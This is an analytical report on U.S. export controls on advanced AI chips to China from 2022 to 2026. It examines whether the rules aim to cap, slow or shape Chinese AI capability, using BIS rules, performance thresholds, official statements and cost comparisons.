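# Do U.S. AI chip export controls aim to cap, slow or shape Chinese AI capability?

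## What do the controls restrict, and how do capping, slowing and shaping differ?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues licences for exceptions. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's leading AI chips, so U.S. rules determine much of what Chinese developers can buy.

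The policy has loosened and then tightened again. Under its 2022 and 2023 rules, BIS would normally refuse to license sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 it made it possible to license sales of the H200. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) puts the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 at 879,000 chips, including AMD's equivalent. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on Chinese companies that use such chips in other countries' data centres.

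The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has cited national security both to tighten and to loosen chip controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the original rule was meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 rule, justifies allowing sales by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the November tightening on the same general ground. Since BIS has given national security as the reason for a ban, a sale and a new restriction, that reason doesn't show whether the government wants to cap, slow or shape Chinese AI, and these aims call for different rules.

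### Why AI needs special chips

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is the multiplication of large grids of numbers. An ordinary computer processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw images, does thousands of small multiplications at once, which makes it far better suited to this work (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). "Compute" usually means the computing power a developer has, which depends on how many chips it has and how fast each one is.

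Developers use compute in two ways. In training, they show a model enormous amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips themselves. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at roughly 25,000, a 2023 figure, and projects that the number will reach millions by 2030.

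The other use is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. A few chips can serve one user, but a popular service needs many because it has many users at once. Inference also depends heavily on memory, because the chip must reread the model's numbers for each small piece of text it produces. Nvidia advertises the H200 largely for its memory, which holds 141 gigabytes and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. The chip runs some language models up to twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100.

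A buyer can use the same cluster of chips to serve shoppers in the daytime and train a model at night, which makes it hard for any policy to allow one use and forbid the other.

### How a licence works

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for a licence. BIS consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to agree. Officials have no default answer under case-by-case review and decide each application on its facts. The January 2026 rule moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

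The default also affects whether companies apply at all. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they don't expect to be refused. A low number of refusals under a presumption of denial is therefore weak evidence that little trade was stopped.

The licence requirement covers Chinese companies abroad as well as shipments to China, so a seller also needs a licence to ship to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import, through remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access above a certain volume.

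BIS also uses the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies rather than types of product. Sellers need a licence to send a listed company American goods that an unlisted company might be able to buy without one. When BIS rewrote the chip rule in October 2023, it also added 13 entities to the list, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Subsidiaries of listed companies could still fall outside the list. BIS closed that gap in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, but then suspended the extension for a year, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

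The Entity List is separate from the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and a company on the Pentagon's list can still get a chip licence. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon* reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025.

### How the rules measure a chip

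To write a rule about "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a designer from changing the score just by quoting a different format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts.

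For the H200, Nvidia publishes a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the 2 in the formula is taken care of. But in the chip's datasheet Nvidia (2023) attaches a footnote to it: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero, and it doubles the advertised speed. TPP leaves it out. So:

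1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations a second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit format gives the same score, 15,832 (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8), as the weighting is meant to ensure. The 64-bit format, which scientists use more than AI developers do, gives only 4,288. Anyone who overlooks the footnote and doesn't halve the 8-bit figure gets 31,664, and would wrongly conclude that the H200 is too powerful for the January 2026 rule, which covers only chips scoring below 21,000. The correct score is well under that limit but more than three times the 4,800 at which the tightest chip controls begin.

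The ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues' paper imply that the H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20, which Nvidia cut down to fit the 2023 limits for China. The B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, scores about three and a half times as high as the H200.

TPP doesn't account for memory, which is a weakness because inference needs it, and the January 2026 rule adds a separate limit on memory speed. BIS can also add up TPP across a building. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each.

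### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first controls on advanced AI chips for China, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
- 17 October 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
- 2 December 2024: New controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chip packages, take effect, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* sets out.
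- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for AI chips worldwide.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- December 2025: President Trump clears the H200 for sale to China, with a 25% fee for the U.S. government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).
- 15 January 2026: BIS replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.
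- July 2026: A Commerce official tells a House committee that H200 shipments to China have begun but are very few.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access takes effect, three days after BIS filed it, by the dates in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee publishes the licence figures, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

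### Cap, slow, shape

Capping Chinese AI means holding its capability below a ceiling. An absolute ceiling would keep any Chinese developer from ever having a model that can do some particular thing, such as design a pathogen or break into a defended network. A relative ceiling would let Chinese models improve every year, provided they stay behind American ones by some margin. BIS came close to a relative cap when it said in the January 2026 rule that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

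Slowing Chinese AI means making a given capability arrive later than it otherwise would. It sets no ceiling, so China still reaches that capability eventually, and the benefit depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

Slowing differs from a relative cap, though people often confuse them because both seem to be about China being behind. Suppose an American lab reaches some capability in January 2027, and a Chinese lab matches it in January 2028 instead of July 2027 because of export controls. The controls have slowed China by six months, and the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones has grown from six months to twelve. Now suppose the American lab is a year late and also reaches that capability in January 2028. The controls have still slowed China by six months, but the lag is zero, so a relative cap has failed. A relative cap is easier to check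 than slowing because it compares the actual progress of two countries, while slowing compares China's progress with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Shaping Chinese AI means changing the conditions under which it develops: whose chips it runs on, who uses them, for what purposes and on what terms. Its capability may rise, fall or stay the same. The best-known version is the dependence argument, which holds that selling American chips to China keeps its developers on American technology and deprives Chinese chipmakers of customers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off the supply will lead China to build up its own chip industry faster. Keeping chips from the Chinese military while letting ordinary companies buy them would also be shaping.

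If a Chinese lab matched the best American model using only Nvidia chips bought under licence, the controls would clearly have failed for anyone who wanted a cap. Someone who wanted to keep China dependent on American chips could tolerate that result, and might even consider it the policy's purpose. If Chinese labs instead trailed by three years but had all switched to chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, those judgments would be reversed.

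The table shows what each aim would require. Its last column uses the example of a Chinese cloud company that asks to buy 100,000 H200s, which is a realistic order size. Tencent got all 150,000 chips it requested, while Business Today reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 and got 75,000.

| Aim | Success | Failure | When to tighten or loosen | Answer to a request for 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
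| Absolute cap | No Chinese developer reaches the forbidden capability | One does, on any chips | Tighten as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips; American progress is no reason to loosen | No, if the chips could help bring the capability within reach |
| Relative cap | Chinese AI stays behind American AI by the chosen margin | The margin shrinks below that | Tighten as China catches up; loosen as the United States pulls ahead | Depends on the totals: yes if the margin survives the sale, otherwise a smaller number or none |
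| Slow | A capability arrives later than it would have without the rule | It arrives just as soon | Tighten where a refusal still costs time; loosen where China can get equal chips anyway | No, unless the company could get as much compute elsewhere just as quickly |
| Shape | Developers use the chips, or serve the users and purposes, that Washington prefers | They switch to Chinese chips, or barred users get access | Loosen when refusals push buyers towards Chinese suppliers; tighten on particular users and uses | Yes, with conditions on who may use the chips and for what |

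A single measure can serve two of these aims. A flat refusal to sell helps both to cap and to slow. A sale with a quantity limit can serve both a relative cap and dependence, since the buyer stays on Nvidia's technology and the total stays below what American customers have. The H200 rule contains such a limit, but the limit alone doesn't show which of the two its drafters had in mind.

The aims conflict over the cloud company's order for 100,000 chips. An official who wants to slow China should refuse it, because the chips would let the company train its planned models sooner. An official who wants to keep China dependent on U.S. chips should approve it, because a refusal would send the company to Huawei. Granting half the order would not resolve the disagreement, since the company would get half of the speed-up and still have a reason to buy the other 50,000 chips at home. If Huawei had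 no chips to spare, the two officials could agree to refuse, because that would delay China without winning Huawei a customer. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how many good chips China can make and how soon, and partly about which outcome matters more.

Shaping is the vaguest of the three ideas. Almost any rule changes some condition of Chinese AI development, so its defenders can say afterwards that it shaped something. The claim is informative only if the person making it names the condition in advance. Shaping goals can also conflict. Someone who wants Chinese companies to depend on U.S. chips would sell to Tencent, but someone who wants to keep chips from companies with alleged military ties would not.

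### Aims and motives

In this report, an aim is an effect on Chinese AI that a government wants. A motive is any reason it has for acting, and some motives have nothing to do with Chinese AI. Revenue from the 25% fee on H200 sales is the clearest example, because the Treasury would collect the same amount whether the chips were used for military or commercial AI. BIS does not list the fee among the conditions in the preamble to its January rule, though press accounts treat it as part of the deal.

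Trade leverage is another such motive. Swanson recounts that the Entity List extension took effect on 29 September 2025 and that BIS published its suspension on 12 November, after trade negotiations with China. Little about Chinese AI can have changed in those six weeks. Phenomenal World (2025) describes China hawks who explained a loosening of the chip controls earlier that year as a search for concessions before trade talks. If they were right, the loosening is poor evidence for any view about capping, slowing or shaping, because a government can trade away part of an aim it still holds.

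Officials state some aims of the controls in rules and speeches, and observers infer others from how the rules work. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* infers that the purpose was to "trap China in a technological cul-de-sac" because Washington restricted the chips, then the tools for making chips, then the parts for making the tools. This inference is reasonable, but it fits an absolute cap and a long delay about equally well.

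We should be equally careful with comments from people who did not write the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the November 2026 rule would help protect America's lead, wording that fits a relative cap. But in its own announcement, BIS spoke of stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions.

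A rule's design can also give the wrong impression of its aim, because rules contain mistakes. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips that had slower data links but nearly all the computing power, and sold them in China until BIS closed the gap in 2023. That correction suggests the gap was more likely an oversight, but someone who read only the 2022 rule could have concluded that Washington was content for China to have nearly full-strength chips.

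## What aims did officials state between 2022 and early 2025?

BIS gets its authority to restrict exports from the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, in which Congress listed the purposes export controls may serve. Officials have to justify every chip rule in terms of those purposes.

### What Congress allowed

Congress told the government to use export controls only after considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for two ends. The first is to restrict goods that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm U.S. national security. The second is to restrict goods where this would significantly further American foreign policy. Congress also listed more specific purposes, including keeping goods out of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and threatening military programmes, preserving America's "qualitative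 military superiority", and protecting human rights. The list does not include holding back a rival's economy or its AI industry.

Some of the clauses are broad, though. An administration that treats a technological lead over China as part of its foreign policy could rely on the foreign-policy clause. Military superiority is relative, so an official who thinks AI will decide wars could use the military-superiority clause to argue for a relative cap on Chinese AI. Congress also wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. But it warned that American companies must stay competitive in world markets, and that officials must keep checking that their controls don't damage American leadership. Someone who wants to sell chips to China can therefore cite the leadership clause as easily as someone who wants to ban the sales.

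The list also limits what we can learn from the rules. Even if officials privately wanted to slow the whole Chinese AI industry, they would still have to justify a rule on weapons and human rights grounds, because those are the reasons Congress accepts. Military language in a rule is therefore only weak evidence that the aim is narrow. Officials can speak more freely in speeches and interviews, although they are also trying to please an audience there.

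### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the broadest statement of the aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. He was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, Sullivan (2022) said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls, on which the United States needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead".

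A sliding scale is a relative cap. If American companies are making the tenth generation of a chip, officials let China buy the eighth. When the eleventh comes out, officials allow the ninth. China can buy better chips each time, but they are still two generations behind.

Sullivan said this no longer suited the strategic environment. For certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic chips (which calculate) and memory chips (which store data), he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He singled out these technologies because progress in computing contributes to much else, from scientific research to weapons.

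His formula sets no target size for the lead. An official who wants a relative cap or a fixed delay can stop adding restrictions once China is far enough behind, but one who wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to add more. If one rule would keep China 24 months behind and a stricter one would keep it 26 months behind, that official should choose the stricter rule and then look for one that extends the lead further.

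The formula itself contains one limit, because a restriction that sets American companies back as much as Chinese ones doesn't increase the U.S. lead. That could happen if Nvidia lost so much Chinese revenue that it had to cut its research. Any other limit must come from the words "as possible", which could cover what the law permits, what allies will accept and what the government is willing to pay. Sullivan didn't say how much weight to give each of these.

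Of the three aims, a maximal lead is closest to slowing, though it does not specify how much delay. It differs most clearly from the old relative cap when American technology improves. A new American chip was a reason to release an older one to China under the sliding scale, but under Sullivan's formula that release would give up part of a lead the United States could have kept.

The speech is limited evidence of what officials wanted the controls to do to Chinese AI, however. Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, and a country can fall further behind in chips while catching up in AI models if its developers learn to do more with each chip. He also spent much of the speech on subsidies and on attracting scientists, which widen a lead by speeding up the United States. When he said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and even degrade their forces over time, his example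 was Russia, which had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He didn't name China in that passage, though he had described the challenge facing the United States as a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership."

After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China. Keeping as large a lead as possible is hard to use as that definition, because no result could show that the government had achieved it.

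### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated a narrower purpose on 7 October. It wrote that it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers further, "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The uses it listed included faster military planning, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

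One aim was to shape how China uses AI. On this account, a chip used to recommend shoes would be harmless, but the same chip would be a threat in a weapons laboratory. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), instead described the aim in terms of who would get the technology. In the BIS press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), he said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

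But BIS applied the rule beyond those uses and users. It put most applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, regardless of the buyer. BIS explained this breadth by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If any company's chips may end up serving the army, and U.S. officials can't tell which will, BIS can keep chips from the army only by denying them to nearly all Chinese buyers.

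This argument is coherent, and it makes the aim hard to identify from outside. The damage to China's civilian AI companies could be a side effect that officials accepted, or part of what they wanted. In a note to clients that October, *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm ArentFox Schiff predicted that the rule would damage China's chip and supercomputer industries, and added that this "was clearly the point". The firm may have been right, but a government that cared only about the Chinese military, and believed what BIS said about military-civil fusion, would have caused much the same damage.

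BIS went further in the part of the rule on chipmaking, writing that China's ability to make certain advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests because those chips can go into weapons. This position comes close to an absolute cap on chipmaking, which would affect AI only indirectly.

### A small yard and a high fence

In an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to answer the fear that the controls would spread. The yard is the set of restricted technologies, and the height of the fence is how strictly the government restricts them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) recalled the earlier speech as one about renewing American economic leadership, so he was probably reassuring businesses and trading partners, who wanted to know how much commerce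 would survive.

The phrase describes the breadth of the controls. It doesn't specify how far behind China should be in the technologies inside the yard, so it doesn't contradict the aim of a maximal lead. A government can restrict a single kind of chip and still want the largest possible lead in it.

Even a "small yard" of restricted technologies could have a large effect. Sullivan said in 2022 that computing, biotechnology and clean energy were "force multipliers" for the rest of technology. If he was right about computing, restricting the best chips also holds back many industries that the controls don't formally cover.

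### The 2023 revision and frontier models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the chip rule in October 2023 after receiving 43 sets of public comments, and its published replies are the closest we have to a record of officials answering direct challenges to the policy. One commenter cited Sullivan's speech as a sign of a major policy change and warned that the United States would struggle to keep such a large lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS replied that Sullivan had been previewing policy and that the controls were consistent with what he had described. It then cited rapid advances that could serve sensitive military activities and human rights abuses as the reason for the controls. BIS therefore linked the controls to the speech but did not say that its goal was the largest possible lead.

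When other commenters raised the economic question, BIS said that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures" and that it wanted to avoid impairing trade for civilian purposes. This rules out the motive of protecting American companies from competition, but not the motive of holding back a rival's AI for security reasons.

Another commenter argued that if Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, banning the newest American chips would have little effect on them, and that China could probably develop better chips itself in time, at greater cost. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. It didn't address the suggestion that the controls would only delay China's development of better chips.

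The rule also focused more on AI models themselves. BIS said it was worried about chips that could train "frontier AI models", the most capable models of their day, because these models had the greatest potential for advanced warfare. It therefore closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. It left out less powerful chips that manufacturers did not design or market for data centres.

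This weakens the distinction between military and civilian buyers, because a frontier model is a general-purpose tool. A model that answers shoppers' questions may also be able to help an officer plan an attack. If officials fear the model itself, it matters less whether the military or an internet company ordered its training.

Officials still described the aim in military terms. Thea Kendler, a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told an audience that the rules covered items for developing AI that would be critical to future military capabilities (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS, spoke of a "clear focus on military applications" in a press release (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*,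 2023). The trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had designed the rules to slow China's development of advanced military AI, though "slow" was the publication's word and BIS wrote in its release of restricting access.

Lawyers noticed how much the rules now covered. Arnold & Porter adapted Sullivan's phrase in the title of a client note, *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) used the word "reshape" in its title, while reporting that BIS gave China's military modernisation as its purpose.

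BIS had to widen the rule just to achieve its original aim, because Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800 to China and Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Officials pursuing the largest possible lead would also have kept widening it, so the expansion alone doesn't show whether their aim grew.

### What did Raimondo say?

Raimondo made her two best-known remarks about the aim of the controls in December 2023, nine days apart. On 2 December, she told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She also warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way "that enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day". She was also asking Congress for more money for BIS, whose budget she put at $200 million.

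On 11 December she was milder in an interview with Reuters, carried in Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023). She said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most AI chips would have commercial uses. She made an exception for the most powerful chips, "which would enable China to train their frontier models".

Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since an official can't both block any chip that lets China "do AI" and encourage Nvidia to sell AI chips there. The interview is the better guide because it fits the October rule, which still let Nvidia sell weaker chips, and because Raimondo was explaining what companies were allowed to do.

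Even the milder version goes beyond the purpose BIS wrote into the rule. BIS was concerned with frontier models because of what they could do in a war. Raimondo contrasted frontier training with commercial use, as if the aim were to prevent the training no matter who did it. If Tencent trained a model as good as the best American one and used it only to sell advertising, China would have a frontier model even though its military had gained nothing directly.

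Raimondo's remark is therefore the clearest official statement of a cap from these years. The cap seems to be relative to the frontier, which moves whenever someone builds a better model. But she said "their frontier models", which might mean the best models China can build. China will always have a best model, so on that reading the United States could only make it worse or later than it would have been. It isn't clear from one sentence in an interview which she meant.

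### The December 2024 rule

In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain countries and companies of concern. The rule restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology.

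BIS linked this to the 2018 Act, in which Congress authorised it to restrict goods that contribute to China's military potential. China's leaders want a world-class military by 2049 and an "independent and controllable" chip industry, meaning one that doesn't rely on foreign suppliers. BIS argued that such an industry is critical to building that military, so equipment that helps to build the industry contributes to China's military potential.

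Each step is plausible, but with enough steps almost anything in a modern economy contributes to military potential. Someone could make a similar case against selling China machine tools or training its engineers. BIS kept the purpose narrow by applying the argument only to advanced chips, and said it had designed the controls to avoid significant effects on global commercial supply chains.

BIS's stated purpose fits slowing best, because impairing a capability weakens or delays it, and BIS named no level that China must never reach. But BIS also wrote that large AI models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That concern would support an absolute cap, because the danger comes from what a model can do and would remain even if the developer had no connection with the Chinese army.

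BIS was also trying to stop China from becoming independent of foreign suppliers. Supporters of the dependence argument share that aim but would pursue it by selling China finished chips. In 2024 BIS was withholding both the best chips and the equipment to make them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration applied the policy to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 January 2025. The rule, formally titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set quotas for many countries and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so a limit on chips alone would have left another way to acquire a frontier model.

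According to Supply Chain Connect's *BIS Introduces New AI Export Restrictions*, the stated purpose of the new restrictions was to "regulate the global diffusion of the most advanced AI models" and of large clusters of chips. In 2022, BIS had written about limiting what China could obtain. With the new restrictions, it was also deciding where in the world companies could build the most powerful AI systems, and on what terms.

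The rule was an attempt at shaping, on a far larger scale than before. The White House openly sought influence as well as security, saying in a fact sheet described by SecureWorld (2025) that the world's AI should "run on American rails". BIS kept its policy of refusal towards China. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) treats frontier models as the main target, and describes controls on the models and on "the computing power to create them". On that reading, the rule would also have supported a relative cap, by making it harder for Chinese developers to find abroad the compute they couldn't import.

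Gibson Dunn's lawyers expected the Trump administration to keep the thinking behind the rule. BIS dropped the rule that May, but officials still hoped that foreign developers would build on American technology. The Biden administration had held this hope for third countries, and Trump officials began to extend it to China.

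## Can limits on chips cap a country's AI capability?

Raimondo wanted to keep China from getting the chips to train frontier models. That would work as a cap only if U.S. rules limited all the compute Chinese developers can use, and if that limit kept their models below some level of capability. The controls of 2022 to 2025 limited only part of that compute. Compute also only loosely determines capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips.

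### What a cap would need

Chinese developers can get their compute from four places:

total compute = imported chips + chips made at home + rented chips + smuggled chips

A cap has to limit every way of getting computing power, because a developer who is short of one can turn to another. If Washington limits only the speed of imported chips, Chinese companies can buy more of the slower ones. If it also limits the number, they can buy from Huawei. If it holds back Huawei too, they can rent chips in Malaysia or pay a smuggler. Chips already in China also add to the country's computing power, and no export rule can take them away.

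| Limit | In the 2022–2025 controls? | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each imported chip | Yes, from October 2022 | Chips just under the line |
| Number of imported chips | No quota for China | Any number of permitted chips |
| Chinese production | In part, through controls on tools and memory | Older tools, stockpiles and Chinese-made parts |
| Rented compute | No | Restricted chips in foreign data centres |
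| Smuggling | Illegal, but hard to detect | False paperwork and shipments through third countries |

Renting chips through cloud services was a large gap in the export controls. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the AI Diffusion Rule, that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

Smuggling was large too. CSIS describes bulk orders of more than $100 million that included whole servers. In an Asia Society essay, a writer who favours strict controls cites a $2.5 billion indictment involving the server maker Supermicro and argues that smugglers can defeat paper declarations by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the chip controls give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or to stop a developer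 from pooling many weaker chips.

### The limit on speed per chip

Under its October 2022 rule, BIS restricted a chip if it scored at least 4,800 TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that scores 4,992, just above the TPP threshold.

Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's data links to 400 gigabytes a second, which put it under the second threshold, and made the H800 from the H100 in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how it reorganised the work so that the slow links mattered less. DeepSeek had to do extra engineering because of the threshold, but it still had the computing power.

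BIS dropped the link-speed threshold in October 2023. Under the new test, it restricts a data-centre chip if either of these is true:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and put them side by side in a server. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 800 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 2.5, which is too low for the density test to restrict it. A chip with the same TPP on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence.

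BIS also set a milder tier of controls that begins at 2,400 TPP for chips of moderate density. The H20 is just below that threshold, at about 2,375 TPP based on the ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues' paper.

### Why a fixed line sets no ceiling

BIS left these thresholds unchanged while chips improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. If the best chip China may buy stays the same, the gap per chip widens at that rate. The H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2023, was almost seven times as fast as the H20, and the B300 of 2025 was 23.6 times as fast as the H20.

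A fixed performance line limits each chip but not the total compute a country can buy, even though the line becomes stricter relative to newer chips. If Chinese companies bought 500,000 H20s one year and a million of the same chip the next, they would add twice as much compute in the second year. They could even keep up with American buyers by raising their orders 62% a year, if American orders stayed level. A fixed line holds down total compute only when something else limits the number of chips, such as their price, Nvidia's supply or the buyer's electricity.

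### Matching 100,000 H200s with slower chips

A company limited to permitted chips needs more of them to reach a given amount of compute. For example, a Chinese company would need 667,000 H20s to match a cluster of 100,000 H200s, because the H200 scores 6.67 times as high.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 667,000 |
| Servers, at eight chips each | 12,500 | about 83,000 |
| Power for the chips | 70 megawatts | 267 megawatts |
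| Price of the chips | $3 billion | $6 billion |

The power figures assume 700 watts for each H200 and 400 for each H20. The table uses $30,000 as the price of an H200, based on the rough price for a data-centre chip that Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND gave on ChinaTalk. Del Sozzo and colleagues' price comparison implies that an H200 delivers twice the TPP per dollar of an H20, so the slower H20 cluster costs twice as much.

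Electricity is the lesser problem. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $100 million a year, compared with an extra $3 billion for chips. China also generates at least as much electricity as the United States, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by McGuire that argues for keeping the controls.

Networking is harder, at least for training. Every chip needs its own connection, so the H20 cluster needs nearly seven times as many connections as the H200 cluster, and more switches to join them. The research group Epoch AI explains that chips in very large clusters spend more time waiting for data from one another. If waiting cut the H20s' speed by a quarter relative to the H200s', the company would need 889,000 H20s, which would cost about $8 billion.

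Slower chips are less of a handicap for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT, a Huawei chip due in late 2026. At the prices it assumed, Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but both chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

The limit on speed therefore at least doubles the price of compute for training. A start-up may be unable to afford that, but a company as rich as Tencent or ByteDance can. Under the 2023 rule, such a company could have ordered as many H20s as Nvidia could supply.

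### Holding back Chinese production

Chinese companies can also buy chips made in China. BIS has tried to keep that supply small by restricting chipmaking tools and memory. These restrictions are the closest the United States has come to capping the supply of chips made in China.

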